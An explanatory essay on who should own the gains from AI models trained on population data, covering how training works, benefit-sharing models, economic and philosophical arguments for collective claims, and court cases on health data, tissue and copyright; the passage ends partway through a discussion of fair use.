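# Who should own the benefits of AI models trained on whole populations' data

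## What is there to own when a model learns from everyone's data?

Artificial intelligence (AI) models learn from data, and some of the most useful data comes from whole populations. Developers have trained models on the health records of 57 million people in England, on the text of the public internet and on DNA from every branch of life. No one person's contribution accounts for the value of any of these collections, but together the contributions make products that companies sell and governments want. Publics and states now claim a share of the gains. Some want money, some want control over how companies use the models, and some want the models themselves. Governments, patients, indigenous peoples and drug companies had similar disputes before AI, over national health databases, stores of blood samples, plant genes and flu viruses, and those disputes left a record of which agreements lasted.

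Before anyone can share out the benefits, it helps to know what exists once a model has learned from the data.

### From data to weights

A model stored on a disk is a long list of numbers, called weights, and a short program that does arithmetic with them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the small processing units that make up the model. Before training, the weights are more or less random and the output is gibberish.

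Training is the process that adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data that developers feed it. Take a language model and the sentence "The patient complained of chest pain". The program hides the last word and calculates a probability for every word that might fill the gap. Suppose it gives "pain" a probability of 0.1. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of that figure, −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a slightly higher or lower value would shrink the error, and moves it a tiny step that way:

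new weight = old weight − step size × (change in error per unit change in that weight)

If "pain" later gets a probability of 0.5, the error falls to about 0.7. Training spreads the pattern that chest complaints often involve pain across the weights because this reduces the error, without anyone typing it in as a rule. According to the Safety Report, training a leading model on billions or trillions of examples takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model with narrower datasets and feedback on its answers.

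A much smaller model makes the conversion easier to see. In *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) used the records of 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, which stores biological samples and linked health data from about half a million volunteers for research. They wrote out each person's medical history as a sequence of diagnoses, with the age at each, and trained a model called Delphi-2M to predict the next diagnosis and how soon it would come. The finished model has 2.2 million weights, between five and six for each person in the training data, and would fit in nine megabytes at four bytes a weight.

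The nine-megabyte model works without the records it was trained on. The team ran it, without retraining, on the histories of 1.93 million Danes. They measured the probability that the model ranks someone who later develops a disease above someone who does not, so random guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.69 on later UK data and 0.67 on the Danish data, even though the Danish records had no information on smoking, drinking or body weight. The team also had Delphi-2M generate 400,000 invented medical histories and trained a fresh copy on those alone. In a test where the original scored about 0.76, the copy scored 0.74.

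A population that closes its database does not cut off the income from a model that has already learned from it. Whoever holds the weights can keep running the model, selling its answers and training new models on its output. Large developers already use the output of one of their models to train another, a technique called distillation.

An individual contributor's position is weaker still. UK Biobank's volunteers were free to withdraw at any time, but a model "does not forget on request" (Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2026, *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*). Withdrawal can stop later uses of a record, but the model's weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

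The advantage fades as treatments change and text goes out of date, so whoever controls fresh data keeps some bargaining power. That power is limited because developers can keep a model current with small rounds of further training and live connections to databases, without repeating the expensive initial training.

### Whose data

A population dataset covers all or nearly all members of a country or people, or comes from them collectively, so no single part accounts for its value. Four kinds matter here, and they differ mainly in how people came to contribute.

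People give the state records when they need a doctor, a school place or a pension, and few can avoid doing so. Foresight, a model that predicts patients' next medical events, was trained on such records after England's National Health Service (NHS) removed personal details from them. According to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs*, the model and the data stay in a secure data environment, a computer system where approved researchers can analyse data but may not take it out. Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England, which runs the service, paused the project in June 2025 after family doctors' representatives objected.

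Volunteer biobanks hold data from people who signed up. Everyone in UK Biobank gave written consent between 2006 and 2010. But the people who agree are not representative of the population. UK Biobank's participants are on average whiter, richer and better educated than the country as a whole.

Developers obtained the public's online writing and culture without any such step. Much of the public training text for language models comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of copied web pages. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that Common Crawl does not filter out copyrighted material or personal information. Its December 2024 archive is 400 terabytes. *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025) lists DeepSeek and OpenAI as users and reports that the archive contains about 12,000 working passwords and access keys, which suggests that the people who posted those pages were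 not thinking of AI training.

People disagree about how much of a model's value comes from this text. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) credits the training material with most of it and calls the companies' own work incidental by comparison, because the material accounts for most of the cost of creating a major model. But cost is a poor guide to value here. Anyone may download Common Crawl, yet few firms have turned it into a leading model, and the Safety Report finds that recent gains have come increasingly from refinement after the first stage of training and from extra computing when the model is used. The text is indispensable, which is a strong basis for claiming a share of the benefits, but that does not settle how large the share should be.

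Genetic sequences from nature have no human authors. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) presents a model trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA. The claimants here are mostly the countries where the organisms live. The United Nations calls such data digital sequence information (DSI), and the members of the UN biodiversity treaty have set up the Cali Fund to collect money from companies that profit from it.

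### What "ownership" can mean

Wilson (2020), in *The Value of Data*, calls data nonrival because many people can use the same records at once without wearing them out. This sets data apart from land or cars and upsets ordinary ideas of property. *Ownership of individual-level health data, data sharing, and data governance* defines owning a thing as having the power or the legal right to keep others from using it. Patients seldom have that power or right over their medical records. In the United States, according to *Creating a data resource*, they can demand a copy but cannot stop the hospital from keeping its own, which the law requires it to do.

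Many people who call for ownership want something other than ownership itself. For example, *Patient data ownership* reviews an argument that property rights would let patients insist on a share of the money made from trading health data. Someone with that aim might not care who stores the files.

The word covers at least five separate rights. Suppose a health ministry lets a company train a diagnostic model on its hospitals' records. The contract might divide things up like this:

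| Right | What the holder can do | Holder in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the data | Decide who may see the records or train on them | The ministry |
| Control of the weights | Run, copy, alter or delete the model | The company |
| A right to use the model | Get answers from it, free or at an agreed price | Public hospitals |
| A share of the income | Receive part of what the model earns | The treasury, at 5% of sales |
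| A say in its uses | Allow or veto purposes, such as setting insurance premiums | A board that includes patients |

Each of these parties could truthfully claim to own part of the benefits and could lose its part while the others kept theirs. If the ministry cut off access to the records, the company would still have the model. If the company went bankrupt and a rival bought the weights, the treasury's 5% and the board's veto would survive only if the contract also bound the buyer.

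Real arrangements split the rights in odd ways. UK Biobank controls access to both its data and Delphi-2M's weights through the same application procedure (Borfitz, 2025, *GPT Model Could Serve as 'Early Warning System' of Disease Risk*). Delphi-2M's code is public, according to The Decoder. Evo 2's makers published its weights, code and training data together.

Perry and colleagues describe how fifteen British choirs worked with Serpentine, a London gallery, on a dataset made specifically for training an AI model. The choirs agreed to the training, and the project had a data steward and legal advice. Even so, the choirs do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates or what happens to it after the exhibition closes.

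In practice, control of the weights is the strongest of the five, because the holder can use the model and earn money from it without permission, unless a contract forbids it. Its legal basis is weaker because weights are unlikely to qualify for copyright, which requires a human author, though *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that there is no settled precedent. Holders therefore rely heavily on secrecy and contracts.

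A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control of them for good, because nobody can recall them. The public mainly gains a right to use the model. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that open weights, without the data and computing behind them, do not enable people to produce such a model or contest it.

### Forms of return

Benefit-sharing means returning part of the gains from a resource to those who provided it. Imperial College London's *NHS data is valuable* sets out a range of methods for health data, and most of them carry over to other kinds:

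- a fee for access, which the user pays once, in stages or by subscription
- a royalty, meaning a percentage of sales, or a similar cut of profits
- shares in the company, sometimes a "golden share", which usually carries a veto over major decisions; a bill from the US senator Bernie Sanders takes up public shareholding in AI companies
- free use of the model by the people or institutions that supplied the data
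- lower prices for products that come out of it
- public services that the income pays for
- open results, which anyone may use

The choice between them depends largely on when anyone can know what the data are worth. Wilson gives the example of a model that predicts which patients will miss hospital appointments. One extra record adds almost nothing to the model, but a slightly better model could save a large hospital a few pence on each of a million appointments a year. Nobody can tell how good the model will be until it is built.

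An upfront fee is therefore a guess at what the data will be worth, and the company is usually better placed to make that guess than the hospital. With royalties or shares, the hospital's return depends on how much value the model eventually produces, and it may get nothing. NHS England allows for upfront payments, subscriptions, milestone payments and royalties, and tells NHS bodies to seek a share in proportion to what they contributed. That rule is reasonable but hard to apply to a model trained on data from a dozen sources.

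Giving a public resource away can bring more benefit than charging for it. Wilson cites GPS, which the US government provides for free and which created markets worth far more than the system cost. The same reasoning supports free gene-sequence archives. But the gains may go to another country, or to a company that sells the finished product back to the public service that supplied the data.

### Durable and legitimate

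Two tests make it possible to compare arrangements as different as a flu-virus treaty and a hospital contract. An arrangement is durable if it kept working under its basic terms through a change of government, a court challenge or a commercial failure. The evidence is what the law or contract required before and after the shock, and whether data, money or products kept flowing. A scheme that exists on paper but no longer delivers any of these has stopped working, and one that has never faced a shock is untested, however long it has run.

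An arrangement is legitimate if it has a proper mandate, gives people a real way to refuse, and is accepted in practice. The mandate can come from an act of parliament, a signed consent form or a community's vote. Whether refusal is real depends on how easily people can find out about it and what it still achieves after training. Acceptance can be judged by how many people join, how many opt out and who sues, though a low opt-out rate is weak evidence of acceptance when hardly anyone has heard of the scheme.

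Surveys are weaker evidence, because respondents don't have to act on their answers, but they do show which terms people care about. Understanding Patient Data, a British body that explains the use of health records, cites a survey in which 6% of the public were comfortable with profit from data in any scenario. The survey also found that 25% were comfortable if there was public benefit as well, 35% were comfortable if some of the profit went back into the health system, and 29% rejected profit altogether. The four figures add up to 95%, so they appear to be separate groups. If so, about two-thirds would accept profit on some terms.

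The views of people who build AI are a poor guide to what the public finds acceptable. In the survey reported in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), 31% of practitioners favoured being able to use copyrighted material without consent, compared with 4% of the public.

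## Why might a whole population, not just each person, have a claim?

People who want a share of what a company earns from their data could each ask for a price. Each price would be close to zero, and 57 million of them would still add up to a small sum. A population that claims more needs a different basis, such as work its members did together, public money they spent, or effects that fall on them as a group.

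### Why one person's data sells for so little

A price has to fall between the least a seller will accept and the most a buyer will pay, and both amounts shrink when the data come from a large population.

People sell their data for little because other people's data already reveal so much about them. Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) explain this in *Too Much Data* with an example of one platform and two almost identical users. Information about either user is worth 1 to the platform. The first user values her privacy at one-half, so she sells. Her data reveal nearly everything about the second user, who now has little left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. But once the second user sells, the first has nothing left to protect either, so the platform can get both users' data for about zero. Economists call this a data externality, because one person's decision to share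 affects people who had no say in it.

The harm depends on how much the second user values her privacy. If she values it at 1 or less, the data are worth at least as much to the platform as to her, so the deal is efficient, but the platform keeps the gains. If she values it at 10, the platform gains 2 and the two users together lose 10.5 for each unit of information revealed about both of them, and the deal still goes ahead. In this model, competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

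*The Economics of Social Data* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, 2020) models a company that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The company has to pay each person only for the extra harm that sharing her own data does her, given that everyone else has already shared theirs. As more people join, the payment per person falls to zero and the total paid stays below a fixed ceiling, while the company's profit keeps growing in line with the number of people. The ceiling depends on how much individuals differ from one another, and a large dataset sometimes costs less in total than a small one.

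This result holds when the company removes identities and sells only the general pattern. If the buyer instead learns about identifiable people and can charge each of them a different price, each person's payment stays above zero no matter how many others take part. Developers who train AI models mostly want the pattern, so a single contributor has little bargaining power.

Sharing data can also help other people. In the same model, patients who pool health data can learn more about their own needs, but in some cases no company can profit from running the pool. The market then produces too little sharing, which is a reason for a public body to step in. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (2026) finds that when a firm discloses data it already holds, other firms change what they charge people who never dealt with the first firm, and some of those people gain while others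 lose.

### What 57 million records are worth, and to whom

Buyers, for their part, offer little because one more record hardly improves a model that has already learned from millions. Suppose the value of a model grows with the number of records, n, like this:

V(n) = a × ln(1 + n)

Here a is a fixed sum of money and ln is the natural logarithm, so each doubling of the dataset adds about the same amount, 0.69a. For the 57 million people in the English health records, the total value is about 17.9a.

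The last record adds only about a ÷ 57 million to the value. If the company pays everyone that amount, it pays out a in total, or 5.6% of the value. It keeps the other 94.4% without cheating anyone in any individual deal.

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides a joint gain differently. It credits each contributor with what they would add if people joined one at a time, averaged over every possible order. The first person to join adds 0.69a and the last adds almost nothing, but everyone is equally likely to be first or last. People whose records are interchangeable therefore get the same share, and the shares add up to the full 17.9a.

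This split divides the full value among the people because it leaves out the company. If the company counts as one more contributor, and the records earn nothing without it, then on average it arrives when half the people are already there. Half the records support 96% of the full value, so the company gets the credit for nearly all of it. The full calculation gives the company about 16.9a and leaves the people with about a, the same 5.6% as before. But if the 57 million act as a single body that can withhold all the records, neither side can earn anything without the other, and the method gives each of them half.

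| How the value is divided | The people's share | Each person's share of a £1 billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets what the last record adds | 5.6% | £0.98 |
| Shapley value, people only | 100% | £17.54 |
| Shapley value, company and separate individuals | 5.6% | £0.98 |
| Shapley value, company and one united population | 50% | £8.77 |

These figures depend on the formula. If value grew with the square root of n, paying everyone what the last record adds would distribute half the total. The example also treats all records as equal, although a record from a patient with a rare disease improves a model more than the ten-millionth record from someone with high blood pressure. It assumes a single company and ignores the cost of building the model, so V is best read as what remains after expenses. More generally, though, when each extra record adds less than the one before, people who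 negotiate separately get less than people who can refuse together.

### Grounds for a collective claim

A weak bargaining position does not prove that someone deserves more. Sellers of sand are in a weak position too. So there has to be some reason why the population deserves a larger share, and the most common one starts from work:

1. Leading language models could not exist without text that the public wrote.
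2. People whose labour supplies a necessary part of a product deserve some of what it earns.
3. Most of these writers received nothing.
4. So the companies owe them, and because nobody can trace most of them, the companies should pay the public as a whole.

OpenAI itself has supported the first step by stating in a legal filing, which *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* cites, that it could not train today's leading models without copyrighted material.

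Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text for 64 language models from scratch. They assumed that people type 30 words a minute without stopping to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. On those assumptions, a novel costs $150 to write. Even so, the text would cost at least ten times as much as the training run for every model, and about 300 times as much for GPT-4. For three of the ten companies they checked, it would cost more than a year's revenue.

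The estimate shows how much work the companies got for free, but not what they owe. People wrote most of this text for their own reasons, sometimes for pay, before anyone wanted it for training. A company that had to commission the text would also buy far less of it. Kandpal and Raffel offer better support for the last step of the argument when they note that most web pages carry no machine-readable record of who wrote them, so even a willing company would not know whom to pay.

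An older argument does not require the claimants to have done any work. Thomas Paine, in *Agrarian Justice*, a pamphlet he wrote in the winter of 1795–96, reasoned about land:

1. In its natural state the earth was the common property of the human race.
2. Farmers made it more valuable, and the added value belongs to them.
3. Nobody could separate the improvement from the soil, so landowners ended up with both.
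4. Every landowner therefore owes the community a "ground-rent" for the soil.

Paine wanted the rent to go into a national fund that would pay everyone, rich or poor, £15 at age 21 and £10 a year from age 50, as a right. A charge of a tenth on inheritances would supply most of the money. He thought cultivation had made land ten times as valuable, so a tenth of its value was roughly the part that nature had provided.

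A trained model resembles Paine's farmland in that nobody can separate the developer's work from the training data. The comparison works better for genetic sequences than for web text, because Paine claimed equal shares only in what nature supplies. He thought equality impossible in things people make, since they contribute unequally.

*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* compares AI companies to the English landowners who, between about 1600 and 1800, fenced off fields that villagers had shared, ending the villagers' rights to graze animals and gather firewood. It argues that AI companies are turning shared knowledge into private wealth in much the same way. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) starts from a similar premise but asks for access instead of money. It argues that people who cannot pay should be able to use AI too, because patents and copyrights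 expire on the principle that knowledge ultimately belongs to the public, and libraries make that knowledge available to everyone. But the comparison with patents and copyrights more naturally supports requiring companies to release their model weights after a set number of years.

The British economist James Meade, a Nobel laureate, argued for public ownership on grounds that did not depend on people's past contributions. In a 1964 book quoted in O'Neill (2015), *Piketty, Meade and Predistribution*, he wrote that very profitable automated industries would need few workers, wages would fall, and a handful of owners would take the gains. He called this the "Brave New Capitalists' Paradise". He thought taxing incomes afterwards would treat only the symptoms, so the state should spread the ownership of capital itself, through public funds as well as more private owners. According to an article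 on openDemocracy, he wanted the state to hold shares across the economy without running the firms, which he called "Topsy Turvy Nationalization". The returns could pay for a "social dividend", an equal and unconditional payment to every citizen. Van Trier, in *From James Meade's 'Social Dividend' to 'State Bonus'*, traces the idea to a paper Meade wrote for the Labour Party in 1935.

Meade's argument would apply equally to a company that had bought all its training data, or to a maker of warehouse robots. It supports a public stake in AI companies but doesn't give anyone a claim over data. It also depends on a forecast that automation will push wages down.

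The case is more direct where taxpayers funded the data. The public paid for a resource that a company profited from, and those who profit from a joint effort owe the others a fair return. Research grants, national health systems and teaching hospitals support many of the datasets used to train AI models on brain recordings, and *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) raises the question of whether companies should give back access, payment or shared infrastructure. Companies can reply that they already pay taxes, but a company that uses public records pays the same rate as one that doesn't, and a company based abroad may pay little to the country that supplied the records.

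Paine made a broader version of this argument. He argued that nobody could get rich alone on an island, so everyone with a fortune owes part of it back to society. This applies to every fortune, so it supports general taxation but gives no special reason to charge AI companies.

In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen starts from what companies do with data. She imagines Adam, a former gang member, who posts photos of his tattoos on a website for enthusiasts and labels them as gang signs to help identify other members. A company buys the website and trains recognition software on the pictures, and the police use the software to detain Ben, who has the same tattoo. Adam agreed to this and has no complaint. Ben never dealt with the company, and no right over his own data would have protected him, because the software was trained on Adam's photos.

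She argues that companies collect data mainly to learn how people resemble one another, and then act on everyone who shares a trait. The people affected therefore have an interest in the data whether or not it came from them. She thinks individual rights cannot represent that interest, so democratic institutions should decide what companies may collect and what they may do with it. She is wary of calling these effects externalities, because pollution is an unwanted by-product, whereas learning about other people is the reason companies want the data. Delphi-2M, the disease model, likewise applied patterns learned from other people to the Danes, who had no part in its training.

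Viljoen's argument supports public control more strongly than public income, because paying Adam would do nothing for Ben. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion from the economics. It recommends rules on inference, such as bans on particular uses, or differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any answer can reveal about one person.

The last argument, about consent, is that people gave their data for one purpose and a company profited from another without asking them, so it should not keep all of the gain. Recruitment materials for brain data typically describe taking part as a contribution to science or better care, and do not mention future commercial models. For web text, according to Kandpal and Raffel, the only formal way to refuse is a file that marks a site as off limits to automated collectors, and companies routinely ignore it. *AI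 and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* adds that nobody could poll everyone who has written on the internet, so consent would have to come from some collective body if it came at all.

This argument does not apply to people who agreed. It is also an odd basis for payment, since many people who object to a use of their data want it to stop. The public is less willing than AI practitioners to allow training without consent, and *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* suggests one possible reason is that people do not think better products make up for companies profiting from unpaid work.

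### Objections and replies

Developers supply the engineers and the chips, and they lose their money if the model fails. Paine accepted the equivalent point about farmers and defended their right to the value they added. This objection rules out any claim to the whole value, including the equal split that gives the people 100%, but not a claim to part of it. The size of that part is harder to settle, because Paine's tenth was a guess and the one-half in the worked example is just what the Shapley method gives two parties who need each other equally.

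A more serious difficulty is that data, unlike the villagers' fields, are nonrival, so a writer whose essay went into a model still has the essay. One reply is that data can lose value without being used up. Wilson notes that data which give someone a competitive advantage lose much of their worth once everybody has them. Models can also compete with the writers they learned from. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (2025) argues that companies that don't pay creators risk depleting their own supply, because creators lose the income and the incentive to produce more. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* describes a strain on the volunteers and editors who look after shared knowledge. Wikipedia now prohibits nearly all contributions written with language models, and more than ten thousand untrustworthy biomedical papers appeared in 2025. This is evidence of damage,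 but it falls well short of showing that the supply of good writing is shrinking.

Hospital records are different, because patients keep falling ill whether or not a company trains on their histories. The objection therefore weakens any claim that patients have lost something. It doesn't affect whether taxpayers deserve a return on what they paid for, or Viljoen's concern about how companies use the resulting models.

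Some people would say the public has already been rewarded with useful products. Bergemann and colleagues observe that most online platforms compensate users with free services, and a patient whose cancer a model detects early has received a benefit worth far more than £17.54. *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* rejects a comparison between AI companies and fertiliser makers, who sell farmers something that raises their harvest, mainly because most scholars don't work for profit and the companies do. But a seller's motives don't make its product less useful to the buyer. A better answer to the objection is that the people who benefit are often not the people who contributed, and that a company can start charging for a free service whenever it likes. In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, a deal is economically efficient yet leaves nearly all the gains on one side, so efficiency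 doesn't tell us whether the split is fair.

One objection is that anyone may read public text, learn from it and earn a living from what they learned. But shared resources often come with rules. The GNU General Public License, which covers much free software, lets people change and redistribute a program only if they pass on the same freedoms. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that where shared pastures and fisheries lasted, their users kept some control over who could take what. The objection is largely right where authors gave their work away without conditions, and Kandpal and Raffel accept that permissive licences reduce what companies owe, but it doesn't apply to medical records, which were never public.

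### Which public?

Anyone who accepts a collective claim still has to decide which group holds it. The answer depends on the argument for the claim, and it differs between data from the internet and data from a health service.

| Basis of the claim | Who could claim over internet text | Who could claim over English health records |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Everyone who wrote online, in any country | Patients, and the staff who kept the records |
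| Common inheritance | All of humanity | Hard to apply, since nature did not supply the records |
| Public money | Taxpayers who funded research and archives | UK taxpayers |
| Effects on others | Everyone the model affects | Patients anywhere the model is used |
| Lack of consent | Authors whom nobody asked | Patients whose records went beyond their care |

For health records, most of the answers point to roughly the same people, and a government already exists that can act for them. For genetic sequences, states have mostly settled the question by claiming authority over the organisms within their borders. No similar rule settles which population has a claim to internet text. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 bill in the US Congress, would give the public half the shares in the largest AI companies. Its summary justifies this by citing "our collective human output" and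 quoting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the "learnings of humanity", but only Americans would receive payments. A Kenyan who has written hundreds of Wikipedia articles contributed on the same terms as American contributors and would get nothing. The bill's other justification, that AI concentrates wealth and power in a few hands, is closer to Meade's and fits a national fund better.

Paine also said the earth belonged to the whole human race, but he proposed a separate fund for each nation, promising £100 each to a French fund and an English one. That works fairly well for land, because every country has some. Only a few countries have leading AI companies, so if each government claimed a share only of the companies within its reach, most of the people who wrote the internet would get nothing.

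## Does the law make anyone the owner?

A population may deserve part of what a model earns without having a legal claim to it. Courts enforce rights that the law already recognises, and patients, tissue donors and writers have sued under several, including privacy and property in their own bodies. Copyright claims have produced the most money, which went to authors and publishers.

### Rights over data, but no property in it

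The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which many other countries have imitated, lets a patient ask a hospital for a copy of her record, correct mistakes, object to some uses and sometimes have the record deleted. She cannot sign these rights away. But she cannot sell one company exclusive use of the record, and she has no right to a share of what anyone earns from it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, said in 2019 guidelines that personal data are not a tradeable commodity, because their protection is a fundamental right.

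If a company lawfully trains a model on a million people's records and earns €500 million, those people have no claim to money, because the GDPR compensates only for damage. If the company broke the rules, each person could sue but would have to prove harm, and the court would base compensation on that harm, not on the company's profit. Regulators could also fine the company up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, and the fine would normally go to a national treasury. Such fines, which require a breach, are the closest the GDPR comes to giving the public a share.

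In one American privacy case, people did get a share of the company that used their data. Clearview AI copied billions of photos from the web to build face recognition software. People sued under laws that included an Illinois statute, which sets fixed damages for using someone's face without consent, even if the person can't prove a loss. The potential damages were more than the company could pay. In March 2025 a federal judge approved a settlement that gave the people in the database a 23% stake, worth about $52 million at the company's valuation a year earlier. Attorneys general from more than twenty states objected, partly because the deal did not stop Clearview's practices.

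Removing names usually weakens a claim further. In *R v Department of Health, ex parte Source Informatics* (1999), a company wanted to buy details of doctors' prescriptions from English pharmacists, without patients' names, and sell them to drug makers. It planned to pay the pharmacists a small amount and the patients nothing. The Court of Appeal allowed this, holding that patients had no property in the prescription or the information on it, and that their privacy was safe if nobody could identify them. Iceland's Supreme Court was more generous in 2003, when it let a daughter object to the transfer of her dead father's records, but the ruling gave her only a right to refuse.

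European law gives database makers something like a property right. Anyone who invests substantially in gathering, checking or presenting the contents can stop others from copying a large part of the database for 15 years. A health ministry might use this right against a company that took its records. But the EU's top court ruled in 2004 that money spent creating the data does not count towards that investment, and hospitals create much of what is in their files.

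### Cells, genes and blood samples

American courts faced a similar question about human tissue long before AI. John Moore had a rare leukaemia, and in 1976 surgeons at the University of California, Los Angeles, removed his spleen on the advice of his doctor there, David Golde. Moore agreed to the operation, but Golde did not tell him that he planned to do research on the tissue. For seven years Moore travelled from Seattle to give blood, skin, bone marrow and sperm. Golde grew a line of cells from Moore's white blood cells, and the university patented it. A biotechnology company promised Golde stock and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

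In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's Supreme Court let Moore sue over Golde's failure to disclose his interests, but not for taking Moore's property. No earlier court had recognised such a property claim, and state law already limited what patients could do with tissue after surgery. The majority also reasoned that the patented cell line was the inventors' product and legally distinct from the cells in Moore's body. They worried about other scientists too, because conversion, the property claim Moore brought, makes people liable for using someone else's property even in good faith. A researcher who ordered cells from a laboratory could be sued by a patient she had never heard of. Justice Allen Broussard objected in dissent that the ruling stopped only Moore from profiting from the cells.

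The distinction between the cells and the cell line would carry over easily to AI, because model weights resemble a medical record even less than a cell line resembles a spleen.

From 1987, families of children with Canavan disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, and several charities gave the researcher Reuben Matalon samples, money and a register of affected families. He found the gene in 1993. Miami Children's Hospital patented it and began charging royalties for genetic tests, although the families had expected cheap, widely available testing. In *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* (2003), a federal judge in Florida dismissed the families' property claim because they had donated the samples without any agreement about what they would get back. He also refused to impose a duty on researchers to disclose their financial interests, fearing it would give donors a veto over research.

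Only the claim for unjust enrichment, meaning keeping a benefit at someone else's expense when fairness requires paying for it, survived. The judge accepted that the families had invested time and money in a joint project. The two sides then settled, and the hospital went on licensing the test for a fee, while scientists seeking a cure could use the gene for free. A population whose records a ministry hands over would find it harder to argue that it was a partner in the research.

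*Washington University v. Catalona* (2007) concerned who controls a collection once people have given to it. William Catalona, a prostate cancer surgeon, had helped build a large store of samples at the university in St Louis. When he left for Northwestern University, he asked the participants to have their samples sent to him, and about 6,000 signed a form requesting this. A federal appeals court ruled that the participants had made a gift to Washington University. Their consent forms described a donation and allowed them to withdraw, but the judges took withdrawal to mean that they could stop taking part, not that they could send their samples elsewhere. So an institution that collects gifts can bargain over them, and the givers cannot overrule it, however many agree.

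The estate of Henrietta Lacks has done better by suing the companies that profited. Doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital took cells from her cervical tumour in 1951 without her knowledge, and these became the first human cells to keep multiplying in a laboratory. Researchers used these "HeLa" cells in work on polio, the human genome and COVID-19 vaccines, according to the University of Maryland. The estate sued Thermo Fisher Scientific, a laboratory supplier, in 2021, and they settled in August 2023 (WBUR, 2023). In 2024 the estate sued the drug company Novartis for all its net profits from the cell line, which the estate described in its complaint as the product of "stolen cells", according to CBS News. Novartis settled in early 2026 (PBS, 2026).

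Both sets of terms are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the estate got a share of profits or a modest sum. Suits against Viatris and Ultragenyx were still pending when Fierce Pharma published *Novartis settles 18-month-old lawsuit from estate of Baltimore woman*. Like the Havasupai tribe, which settled with Arizona State University over blood samples in 2010, the estate settled without a ruling that others could rely on. It also has an advantage that 57 million patients lack, because the whole product comes from one identifiable woman.

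### What training does to these rights

Privacy rights apply to personal data, so it matters whether a model's weights still contain any. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board declined to treat every model as anonymous. Regulators must decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set or that ordinary questions would bring out such data. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

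Delphi-2M, the disease model trained on UK Biobank, is nine megabytes in size, or about 22 bytes for each person in its training data. That is enough for about 22 characters of text, so the model cannot hold everyone's medical history word for word. It might have memorised a few unusual histories, and only testing could show whether it did. If a regulator accepted that the model was anonymous, the volunteers would still have rights over the original records, but not over the model. A developer who protects privacy well therefore owes contributors less under this law.

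If a company trained a model unlawfully, the EDPB allows regulators to order it to delete the dataset or even the model. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, made the photo app Everalbum delete face recognition models it had trained on users' pictures without proper consent. The threat of deletion gives regulators leverage over a company, but deleting the model leaves no income from it to share.

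Individuals who change their minds have less power. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier uses unlawful. An engineer also cannot simply remove one patient's contribution from a trained model, because each record slightly changed many weights and later records changed them again. The only certain way to remove it is to retrain the model without the record. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method that needs less computation. The developer splits the data into separate parts, trains a small model on each, and combines their answers. When someone withdraws, only the model trained on her record needs retraining.

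If 57 million records were split into 20 parts, one withdrawal would require redoing about a twentieth of the full training. But if 100 people scattered at random withdrew, the chance that any particular part contained none of their records would be about 0.6% (0.95^100), so the developer would probably have to retrain nearly everything. The developer can wait and handle requests in batches, but the model trained on each part still learns from less data, which usually makes it worse.

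Developers, meanwhile, can exclude others from their models. Trade secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret, as long as its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Unpublished model weights fit that description well, and the protection lasts as long as they stay secret. Contracts cover much of what trade secret law does not, since developers commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the answers they buy. Together, these protections give a company most of what ownership would, even though no law names it the owner.

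A health service can use the same tools, because its records are not public either. It can refuse access until a company agrees to pay royalties or to delete the weights when the contract ends. It has to set these terms before training, since it will have little to withhold afterwards. People who have already posted their writing online can't claim it is secret, and most never had a contract.

### Copyright pays its owners

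Most people who write online own copyrights, because copyright normally arises as soon as someone writes a post. The public therefore holds an enormous number of copyrights in the text that trained today's models. But hardly anyone registers a forum post, and an American author must register a work before suing over it. Only those who register early can claim statutory damages, which start at $750 a work.

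Developers sued in the United States usually argue that training is fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) counts dozens of suits over AI training, and only one has produced a ruling from a federal appeals court.

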